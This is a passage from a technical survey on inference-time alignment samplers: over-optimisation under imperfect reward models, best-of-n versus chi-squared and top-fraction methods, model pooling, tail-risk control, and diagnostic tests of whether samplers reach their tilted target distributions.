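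Every hard case must also involve a strong tilt. If $r/\beta$ varies by at most $D$, rejection sampling takes at most $e^D$ draws on average, so sampling can become intractable only if $D$ grows faster than the logarithm of the dimension. In the PARTITION proof, $D$ is at least $d + 5$ whenever the list has a solution, and the target concentrates on outputs that may have a base probability of only $2^{1-d}$. Raising $\beta$ until $D$ is about 5 reduces the work for any of these problems to about 150 draws per sample, but it also makes the preference for high rewards much weaker.

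The theorems are most useful for judging general claims. No method can sample accurately for every differentiable reward with a fixed amount of computation, so a developer who sees that claim should ask what structure the method relies on. The guarantees for efficient samplers assume exact scores, but a strong tilt can magnify the errors of a learned score. These guarantees also don't apply directly to most learned reward models, which are neither convex nor functions of just a few linear combinations of the output.

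## Sampling when the reward is an imperfect measure of quality

Over-optimisation can come from a sampler that doesn't sample accurately from the tilted distribution, as with plug-in guidance, and a better sampler fixes that. It can also come from a reward model that overrates some outputs. The tilted distribution then gives those outputs too much probability, so even exact samples from it can be bad.

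### One overrated output

We can add a fourth answer to the three-answer example, with a base probability of one in a million. It is nonsense and should get a reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 4. The model scores the other three answers correctly, at 0, 1 and 2.

| $\beta$ | Tilted probability of the nonsense | Mean score from the reward model | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
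| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.28 | 8.7% | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 3.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Overrating an output by $\Delta$ multiplies its weight by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for $\Delta = 4$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The nonsense becomes more likely than the third answer when $10^{-6} e^{4/\beta} > 10^{-2} e^{2/\beta}$, or $\beta < 0.217$. As $\beta$ decreases, the true reward peaks near $\beta = 0.28$ and then collapses, while the measured reward keeps rising. A developer who checked the reward model on 10,000 base-model outputs would miss the fault 99% of the time, because the base model produces the nonsense with probability only $10^{-6}$.

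### The best any method can do

Huang and colleagues ask how much quality an imperfect reward model must cost. Let $r_{\text{true}}(x)$ be the true reward, which the sampler can't see, and suppose that it and the reward model $r(x)$ both lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The reward model's mean squared error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[(r(x) - r_{\text{true}}(x))^2\right].$$

The average is over base-model outputs because developers usually fit reward models to such outputs. The benchmark is a competing distribution $q$ with a high true reward, and a method's shortfall is the difference between $q$'s mean true reward and its own. The other important quantity is the coverage coefficient, the earlier measure of coverage (larger is worse) applied to any distribution $q$:

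$$C(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

Take any method that draws outputs from the base model and looks up their rewards and base probabilities. For any $C \ge 16$ that some distribution can reach, Huang and colleagues prove that there are a true reward, a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ and a competitor with coverage at most $C$ for which the method's shortfall is at least

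$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}.$$

More computation can't reduce this loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 100$, the loss is 0.25, a quarter of the range if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that two disjoint sets of outputs, $A$ and $B$, each have base probability $1/C$, and the reward model scores every output 0. The true reward is $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on one of these sets, the good set, and 0 everywhere else. The mean squared error is then $\frac{1}{C} \cdot C\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$, whichever set is good. The competitor samples only from the good set and has coverage $C$. The sampler's output distribution can't depend on which set is good, and it gives at least one of them probability $1/2$ or less. If that set is the good one, the sampler's expected reward is at least $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ below the competitor's.

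Coverage also limits the damage that a wrong reward can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model overrates the outputs of any distribution $q$ by an average of at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,|r(x) - r_{\text{true}}(x)|\right] \le \sqrt{C(q)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the four-answer example, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.004, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the tilted distribution has a coverage coefficient of about 454,000, so the limit is 2.70. The actual gap is also 2.70, since the measured reward is 3.33 and the true reward is 0.63.

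### Why best-of-n gets worse when n is too large

Best-of-n raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of $n$, so its coverage coefficient is at most $n$, and the reward model overrates its outputs by at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ on average. Huang and colleagues combine this with the risk of drawing too few good outputs. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

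Doubling $n$ halves the first term and raises the second by 41%. At first the extra draws mostly help, because they produce outputs as good as the competitor's. Later they mostly produce rare outputs that the reward model scores too highly. These outputs barely affect $\varepsilon$, which is an average over the base model, but best-of-n picks them whenever they appear.

The best choice of $n$ makes the bound proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms, whereas the lower limit for all methods is proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these two powers are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall of best-of-n is at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for every $n$. Best-of-n does better when the competitor never raises any output's probability by more than a moderate factor $C_\infty$, since about $C_\infty \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$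 draws then reduce the shortfall to roughly $\sqrt{C_\infty \varepsilon^2}$.

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and OASST, a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. For each problem, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew subsets of size $n$ from them. As $n$ increased, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the score from OASST kept rising. At $n = 8{,}192$, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 12.1% lower, in relative terms, than with a single ordinary sample.

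### Chi-squared regularisation

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound suggests penalising the coverage coefficient directly. Huang and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(C(q) - 1\right),$$

where $C(q) - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence from the base model. The best $q$ is $p(x)$ times the weight

$$w(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x) - c}{\beta}\right\},$$

with the cutoff $c$ chosen so that the average weight is 1. The weight grows only linearly above the cutoff because the penalty is quadratic in $q(x)/p(x)$, so raising that ratio by another unit costs more each time. Under a KL penalty, the extra cost grows only like the logarithm of the ratio, which gives the exponential weight. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the linear rule multiplies any probability by at most 11, while the limit for the exponential rule is about 22,000.

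In the four-answer example with $\beta = 0.005$, the cutoff is 1.5. The third answer has probability 99.95%, the nonsense has 0.05%, and the mean true reward is 1.999. The exponential tilt achieves at most 1.55 at any temperature. The two methods' values of $\beta$ aren't comparable, because they multiply different penalties. The linear weight still fails if $\beta$ is below two millionths, because the cutoff then rises above 2 and only the nonsense remains.

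The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, first draws $n$ outputs from the base model, sorts their rewards and finds the cutoff at which the outputs' average weight is 1. It then applies rejection sampling with these weights. In the example, this takes about 500 draws per accepted output, while rejection sampling from the exponential tilt at $\beta = 0.25$ takes about 200,000.

Best-of-n uses the single number $n$ both to search and to limit over-optimisation. In the new algorithm, $\beta$ sets the limit, and a larger $n$ only brings the samples closer to a fixed distribution. Once $n$ is somewhat larger than $R_{\max}/\beta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

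$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, all three terms are equal, and the result matches the lower limit up to a constant. If accuracy began above this guarantee, it can still fall a little as $n$ grows, but not below the guarantee. Developers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C$, however, so they have to tune $\beta$.

The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single sample, with standard errors between 0.8 and 2.0. ArmoRM is a larger and better reward model.

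| Base model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, chi-squared | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, the new method turns a loss into a small gain. With the strong one, best-of-n does at least as well, and much better for Mistral-7B. On one problem that Huang and colleagues plotted, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so being cautious about high scores could only hurt there. The comparison also favours the new method, because it uses the best $\beta$ for each case but keeps $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n.

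Huang and colleagues found that the two methods perform about equally when $n is well chosen. They suspect this is because the true reward is binary, with each answer either right or wrong. The ideal competitor is then the base model conditioned on answering correctly, which raises every correct answer's probability by the same factor. This makes $C_\infty$ equal to $C$, the case in which best-of-n is close to optimal.

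### Judging by win rate

Block, a co-author of that paper, reconsidered its conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that mean true reward is often the wrong criterion, since people usually compare two answers rather than score each one. They instead use the win rate, which is the probability that the method's output has a higher true reward than a fresh sample from the base model, counting ties as half.

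They also replace the mean squared error, because multiplying all scores by ten changes it greatly but doesn't change which output best-of-n returns. Their pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$ is the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two base-model outputs differently, where a pair tied under only one of them counts as half a disagreement. In the four-answer example, this error is about one in a million.

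Either error can be small while the other is large. Rescaling the rewards can make the squared error very large while the pairwise error stays at zero. Conversely, if most outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can put many pairs in the wrong order.

The third change concerns coverage. Sriraman and Block use the part of the competitor's probability that exceeds $k$ times the base probability,

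$$E_k(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\max\left\{0,\ \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - k\right\}\right].$$

Up to a constant, best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is then at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}\,L + E_{n/L}(q), \qquad L = \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}).$$

The two terms again represent over-optimisation and too little search. Here, though, for every method there are problems on which its shortfall is at least a constant times the minimum of $k\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + E_k(q)$ over $k$. Best-of-n with the right $n$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound assumes that no single output has positive base probability, which is nearly true of long texts but not of short answers.

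The conclusion is different for win rate because the hard cases for mean reward involve rare outputs with very high true rewards. Missing these outputs lowers the mean a lot but hardly affects the win rate, since an output that is slightly better than nearly all others already wins nearly every comparison.

Making $n$ too large still does harm, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ outputs and returning a random one from the top $n/k$ by score. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the returned output approaches the base model conditioned on scoring in the top fraction $1/k$, which is tilting with a hard constraint. The shortfall is at most a constant times $E_k(q) + k\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + 1/n$, and extra draws reduce the last term without changing the others. With a million draws in the four-answer example, best-of-n returns the nonsense answer 63% of the time, while choosing at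 random from the top 1% returns it 0.01% of the time.

The paper also constructs problems in which the win-rate shortfall of the chi-squared method, even with the best $\beta$, is arbitrarily many times that of the top-fraction method. It contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such problems arise.

Sriraman and Block prove that when rewards are unbounded, a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about the mean true reward, whatever the method, because comparisons depend only on the order of the outputs and not on the size of the gaps between them. Their construction gives a set of top outputs the same score, although a small part of the set is worthless and the rest has true reward $V$. Because the scores are equal, the sampler returns worthless outputs with some small probability, while the competitor never does. The pairwise error and $E_k(q)$ can both be arbitrarily small,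 but the sampler's loss is proportional to $V$, which has no limit.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. If the size of the reward measures something real, such as a molecule's binding strength, mean reward is the natural criterion and the argument against best-of-n holds. Win rate suits chat answers that people compare in pairs, though it counts a disastrous answer as just one lost comparison.

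The guarantees extend to comparisons with another model, such as a stronger chatbot, but they get worse in proportion to the largest ratio of that model's probabilities to the base model's. This ratio can be extremely large for long texts. Sriraman and Block call a similar assumption in the earlier paper unlikely to hold.

### Tempering and pooling models

Another way to protect against a faulty reward is to give the base model more weight. Wang and colleagues use the tempered target $p(x)^\alpha \exp(r(x)/\beta)$, in which setting $\alpha = 2$ makes outputs that are rare under the base model much rarer. In the four-answer example at $\beta = 0.2$, this lowers the probability of the nonsense answer from 67% to 0.01% and raises the mean true reward from 0.63 to 1.33. However, it also makes rare good answers less likely.

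In the picture-question test with an artificial reward, the base model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Following the reward alone gives the reward's accuracy, however low. Combining the model and the reward with fitted weights generally beat using either alone. When Wang and colleagues forbade negative weights on the reward, accuracy declined gradually to the base model's as the reward got worse.

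They then pool several models. The target is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i \omega_i s_i(x))$, where $s_i(x)$ is the score from model $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its weight. They call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. One model generates the candidates, soft best-of-n chooses among them, and gradient ascent fits the weights on questions with known answers.

Pooling helps most when the models make different mistakes. In a simplified model with right-or-wrong answers and Gaussian scores, Wang and colleagues show that $m$ equally good judges, whose scores have correlation $\eta$, reach an accuracy of

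$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1 + \eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in each judge's score and $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. With $\sigma = 2$, one judge is right 69% of the time and four independent judges 84%. If the correlation is 0.5, four judges reach only 74%, and no number of them can exceed 76%.

The main test pooled four small language models on GSM8K, with 200 questions for fitting and 1,119 for testing. The table gives accuracies averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates. "Best-of-n" is the best of several versions that rank candidates by one model's score or by the unweighted sum of scores.

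| Model that generates | One sample | Best-of-n | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Fitting the weights improves on the best simple ranking by at most about 3 points, and not at all when the strongest model generates the candidates. For the first two generators, most of the weight goes to Phi-3.5-mini. A single sample from that model is more accurate than any of the three weaker generators with up to 200 candidates.

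The scores in this test are log-probabilities averaged over tokens, which prevents a bias towards short answers. But the formula that corrects for the distribution the candidates were drawn from requires the full log-probability. The sampler therefore targets the generating model tilted by a fitted reward, not the pooled distribution.

### Controlling the worst outputs

The mean reward can be high even when a few outputs are terrible, such as an unstable molecule or a robot path that ends in a collision. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) replaces part or all of the mean reward in the KL-penalised objective with the mean reward over the worst share $s$ of outputs, a measure known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

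If the objective counts only the worst share, the optimum is still a tilted distribution, with the weight

$$w(x) = \exp\left(\frac{\min(r(x), M)}{s\beta}\right).$$

This is the clipped reward at a lower temperature. With $s = 0.2$, reward differences below the clip level $M$ count five times as much as in the ordinary tilt. Existing diffusion samplers need only the new weight and a value for $M$. The objective can have several local optima in $M$, so Liang and Yu add a small quadratic penalty and search by repeatedly discarding a third of the remaining interval. The whole search needs only one batch of base-model outputs.

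The method was built into SVDD, a sampler that draws several candidates at each denoising step and favours those with the highest estimated value. The synthetic test used a heavy-tailed two-dimensional distribution, and lower costs are better. The image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "cat", and higher scores are better.

| Test | Measure | Base model | SVDD | SVDD with tail control |
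|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cost | Mean | 2.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| | Worst fifth | 8.38 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Compressibility | Mean | −96.0 | −73.0 | −67.1 |
| | Worst fifth | −123.4 | −89.7 | −78.4 |
| Aesthetic score | Mean | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| | Worst fifth | 5.46 | 5.52 | 5.53 |

Tail control also improved the mean, although its objective doesn't guarantee this. One likely reason is that the two versions of SVDD ran at the same nominal $\beta$, so the tail-control version tilted low-reward outputs up to five times as strongly. In the synthetic test, though, Liang and Yu also report a better trade-off between tail cost and likelihood under the base model across several temperatures.

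The stronger tilt magnifies errors in the estimated values. For rewards with a range of 1, $\beta = 1$ and 50 denoising steps, the paper's bound on the total variation error is about 10 times the value error for the ordinary tilt, but about 525 times for pure tail control with $s = 0.2$.

The method controls the tail of the measured reward, so it protects against an overrated output only if the clip level is low enough. In the four-answer example with $s = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best clip level is 2. After clipping, the nonsense has no higher a reward than the third answer, and its probability falls from 20% under the ordinary tilt to 0.01%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best clip level rises to 4, and the sampler returns the nonsense almost every time, compared with 67% of the time under the ordinary tilt.

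## Testing whether a sampler reaches its target

A high average reward doesn't show that a sampler has reached its target. At $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted distribution over the three answers has a mean reward of 0.83. A sampler that always gives the third answer has a higher mean reward, 2, but is not sampling from the target. Testing should start with problems that have known answers, then move to real outputs.

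### Known-answer tests

The first test runs the sampler, with the settings planned for real use, on problems where a formula gives the target. For a Gaussian base with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $r(x)/\beta = \frac{1}{2}x^\top A x + b^\top x$, Pachebat and colleagues give the tilted covariance and mean:

$$\Sigma^* = (\Sigma^{-1} - A)^{-1}, \qquad \mu^* = \Sigma^*(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + b).$$

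The target exists if $\Sigma^{-1} - A$ is positive definite. For a mixture, the same formulas apply to each mode. The tilt also multiplies the mode's probability by

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\Sigma^*|}{|\Sigma|}}\, \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^{*\top}\Sigma^{*-1}\mu^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

before rescaling. The sum of these products is $Z$.

A test with a single Gaussian target can reveal that a sampler produces too little variance. With a standard Gaussian base, reward $-(x-2)^2$ and $\beta = 1$, the target variance is 0.333, but a stochastic sampler guided by one completion gives 0.245. With 1,000 outputs, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 4.5%, so this 26% shortfall is easy to detect. Mean reward would make the faulty sampler look better than the target, at $-0.32$ compared with $-0.78$.

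A two-mode mixture exposes wrong mode weights if the reward favours one mode. With equally weighted modes at $-2$ and 2 and $r(x)/\beta = x/2$, the left mode should have probability 12% and the right mode 88%, and the variance within each mode should stay the same. The mixture test of Pachebat and colleagues can't detect wrong weights because their reward increases at right angles to the line between the modes, so tilting only shifts the base distribution by 2 units.

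The test also showed that the fine-tuned models were inaccurate. Since the target has the same shape as the base, an accurate model should have about the base model's negative log-likelihood of 3.28 nats. The fine-tuned models had 6.34 to 7.23 nats, and the squared error in their mean was 1.59 to 2.20, compared with 0.0043 for the base model. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method recovers the target.

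A mixture can also test whether a sampler finds a rare region. In the two-mode test of Madhow and colleagues, the rewarded region has a base probability of 0.00114, and the exact tilt at $\beta = 0.2$ raises this to 14.5%. Their sampler put as much probability there as best-of-45 did, which implies about 5%. Keeping the best of three sampler outputs raises this to 14.3%, which explains why doing so brought their samples close to the target. They would have had no basis for choosing three without knowing the exact answer.

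A small discrete tree can show whether a sampler's early steps are biased. In the two-token tree, the first token under the target is *b* 57.4% of the time, and the third answer then follows 45.1% of the time. The earlier sampler that used the mean reward at the first token produces *b* only 50% of the time, but it samples correctly after *b*. Counting first tokens in 1,000 outputs is enough to detect this 7.4-point gap, because the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the count at each depth shows which step causes the error.

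### Reweighted reward histograms

On a real problem the target has no simple formula, but its distribution of rewards follows from the base model's. All outputs with reward $s$ have the same weight, so

$$P^*(r = s) = \frac{P(r = s)\, e^{s/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $P$ is the probability under the base model. The developer draws a large batch from the base model, makes a histogram of its rewards, multiplies each bar by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales. The sampler's reward histogram should match the result.

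It also helps to plot the logarithm of the ratio of the sampler's bars to the base model's bars. An exact tilt gives a straight line in $s$ with slope $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the log ratio should rise by 2 from each of the three answers to the next. For best-of-4 it rises by 1.54 and then by 0.15, so best-of-4 hardly favours the third answer over the second, relative to the base model.

Madhow and colleagues report enough figures from their story-writing test to apply this check. Each story could earn a reward of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Without guidance, 52.0% of LLaDA's stories earned a reward of 1, and the mean reward was 0.766. These figures limit the target's share of stories with a reward of 1 to a narrow range.

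| $\beta$ | Perfect stories under the target | Stepwise rejection | Learned bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72–73% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| 0.3 | 81–83% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 83.2% | 81.8% |

At $\beta = 0.1$ both samplers fall short of the target by at least 14 percentage points, too large a gap to be sampling error. Stepwise rejection follows the estimated soft values exactly, so its shortfall must come from errors in those estimates.

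Matching the histogram is necessary but not sufficient. Tilting also preserves the base model's proportions among outputs with the same reward, and a histogram can't show whether a sampler does so. The KL divergence splits into these two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_r \,\|\, p^*_r) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_r}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s))\right].$$

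Here $q_r$ and $p^*_r$ are the distributions of the reward, and $q(\cdot \mid s)$ and $p(\cdot \mid s)$ are the distributions of outputs with reward $s$. A sampler whose correct answers are all identical can match the target's reward histogram exactly and still have a large second term. To check the second term, developers can compare the sampler's outputs with base outputs of similar reward, for instance by length or subject.

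The histogram comparison is unreliable when too few base samples have rewards to which the target assigns substantial probability. A bar containing $k$ base samples has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the rare-region test, 32% of batches of 1,000 base samples contain no rewarded sample, so their reweighted histograms show 0% where the target has 14.5%. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 88,000 base samples.

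In that situation, the developer can still compare the sampler's outputs at neighbouring temperatures. If the sampler is exact, its mean reward rises with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this identity to find the weakest tilt that reaches a required mean reward. In the Gaussian example at $\beta = 1$, the rate and the variance are both 0.81 for the exact tilt. For the stochastic sampler guided by one completion, the rate is 0.52 and the variance is 0.19, so that sampler fails the test. However, a sampler can pass even if it misses the same mode at every temperature.

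### Two-sided bounds on log Z

The third test covers the whole distribution. Suppose first that we can compute the sampler's probability $q(x)$, as for a fine-tuned language model. We average the same quantity over the sampler's outputs and over exact samples from the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)w(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\log\frac{p(x)w(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \log Z + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q).$$

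The first average is a lower bound on $\log Z$ and the second is an upper bound. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the unknown $\log Z$ and leaves the sum of the two KL divergences, called the symmetrised KL divergence. If the base model is the sampler for the three answers, the bounds are 0.220 and 1.665. The gap is 1.44 nats, which is the sum of the earlier divergences, 0.527 and 0.917.

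For a particle method we can't compute $q(x)$, because many different sets of particles can return the same output. Zhao and colleagues use the estimate $\hat Z$ instead. In ordinary runs, the average of $\hat Z$ is $Z$. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of $\log \hat Z$ is then at most $\log Z$.

The upper bound comes from planting an exact target sample in the run. One particle must follow this sample at every step, while the sampler extends and resamples the others as usual. Planting makes each possible run $\hat Z/Z$ times as likely as it would be otherwise. The average of $1/\hat Z$ is then at most $1/Z$, so the average of $\log \hat Z$ is at least $\log Z$.

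The gap between these two averages is the symmetrised KL divergence between ordinary and planted runs. The returned output is one part of a run, and ignoring the other parts can't increase a KL divergence, so the gap is an upper bound on the symmetrised KL divergence between the sampler's outputs and the target. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved the corresponding result for annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of intermediate distributions.

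For importance resampling with four draws from the three answers, the bounds are 0.418 and 1.196. The gap is 0.78 nats and the true divergence is 0.64. With 100 draws, the gap is about 0.07 and the true divergence about 0.01. A small gap therefore shows that the sampler is accurate, but a large one doesn't show that it is inaccurate.

The upper bound needs exact samples because a sampler's own outputs contain no evidence of what it misses. The earlier model never gives the third answer but gives the other two in the right ratio, so $p(x)w(x)/q(x)$ is 1.565 for every output. The lower estimate is therefore always 0.448 and the effective sample size is at its maximum, with no sign that $\log Z$ is 0.747. An exact sample is the third answer 26% of the time, and since $q$ gives that answer probability zero, the upper bound is infinite.

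*On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) reports upper bounds for this reason. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) found the lower bound unreliable for comparing samplers of molecular structures.

Zhao and colleagues found a milder case when they weighted stories by a classifier's probability of toxicity. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$ was 0.98 nats for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and 1.11 for their contrastive method. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q)$ was 1.32 for PPO and 1.07 for the contrastive method, which suggests that PPO left out more of the target.

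If the weight is the likelihood of an observation, developers can get exact samples from the target by drawing outputs from the base model and simulating an observation from each, as DEFT does to make its training pairs. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) used this idea to test samplers in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. As *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) points out, it works only for simulated data, so a good result doesn't guarantee accuracy on a real photograph.

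For other rewards, developers can use rejection sampling if they know an upper bound on the weight. This may be too slow for everyday use but fast enough for a test, which needs far fewer samples. If it is still too slow, they can test at a higher $\beta$. They can also use samples from a long run of a trusted sampler, but *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming* (2016) warns that the bound is then only as reliable as that sampler.

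One exact sample is enough to compute an upper estimate, but not to rule out missing modes. Ten exact samples all miss the third answer 5% of the time. The estimates also vary between runs. The probability that an ordinary run overestimates $\log Z$ by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$, and the same bound holds for a planted run underestimating it by more than $b$ nats. The guarantee applies to the average gap, so developers should average over many runs and many exact samples.

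### Diversity, fidelity and cost

Even a correct tilt usually loses some diversity, so developers should compare a sampler's diversity with the target's. They can estimate the target's diversity by reweighting base samples, if enough of those samples have high rewards. Samplers can lose more diversity than the target requires. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that, as the tilt grows, resampling from a fixed set of candidates puts all the probability on the single best one, even if the target contains many other equally good outputs.

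The KL divergence from the base model measures fidelity. If a sampler $q$ has the same mean reward as a tilt $p^*$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

Any KL divergence beyond the minimum for that reward therefore equals the distance from the tilt. For best-of-4 on the three answers, this distance is $0.218 - 0.191 = 0.027$ nats.

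A fair comparison of computation includes all calls to the base model and the reward function per usable output, as well as gradients, value networks and training. Madhow and colleagues count only base-model steps during sampling, and by that measure learned bounds at $\beta = 0.3$ use 40% fewer steps than best-of-2. But training the value network and the bounds took at least 7,500 base-model stories, so the learned bounds save base-model computation overall only after about 9,500 outputs. However, best-of-2 calls the reward function twice per output, while the learned bounds need it only during training.

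Their comparison with particle methods at $\beta = 0.1$ also depends on counting a whole run of $K$ particles as one usable output. They measured the total variation distance between each method's reward histogram and that of stepwise rejection. They gave the particle method its best resampling threshold for each $K$ and used equal numbers of outputs for both methods, since small samples inflate the measured distance. The learned bounds gave the smaller distance in every setting.

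Stepwise rejection is the wrong reference for judging accuracy, since it produces 83% perfect stories where the target has 98%. A particle method corrects errors in the intermediate values. With enough particles, it should approach 98% if the value network scores finished stories correctly, but that improvement would count as an error when measured against stepwise rejection. The particle method tested here also picks its output uniformly at random, ignoring any weights accumulated since the last resampling. The results show that learned bounds imitate stepwise rejection with little compute, but not that they sample from $p^*$ more accurately than particle methods do. The reweighted base histogram would be a better reference, and it is easy to estimate here because about half of the unguided stories are already perfect.

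### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance too small and mean too close to or beyond the optimum in the Gaussian test | Guidance from a predicted clean output or one completion | Damp the reward, or correct the samples with particle weights |
| Variance too large and mean too close to the base model's | The starting noise still influences the output | Run the noising process for longer, use a memoryless schedule, or tilt the starting noise |
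| Correct shape within modes but wrong mode weights | Reward gradients carry too little information about distant modes | Use particles, or a guidance estimate that doesn't differentiate the reward |
| First tokens have the wrong frequencies, but later choices are correct | A biased early estimate of $h$ | Average weights instead of rewards, or use a sampler that can delete tokens |
| Log-ratio of reward histograms flattens at high rewards | Too few draws, or a clipped weight | Draw more outputs, or raise the clip level if the high rewards are trustworthy |
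| Reweighted histogram changes greatly between batches | Too few base samples with high rewards | Draw more, or test at a higher $\beta$ |
| Correct reward histogram but little variety | Particles with shared ancestors, or a trained model that covers few modes | Resample less often and use separate runs, or train on samples from the target |
| Stable lower bound on $\log Z$ but a much higher upper bound | The sampler misses part of the target | Improve the proposal's coverage, then repeat the test with new exact samples |
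| Outputs pass every test but are poor | The reward function overrates some outputs | Improve the reward function, raise $\beta$, or use a weight that grows more slowly |
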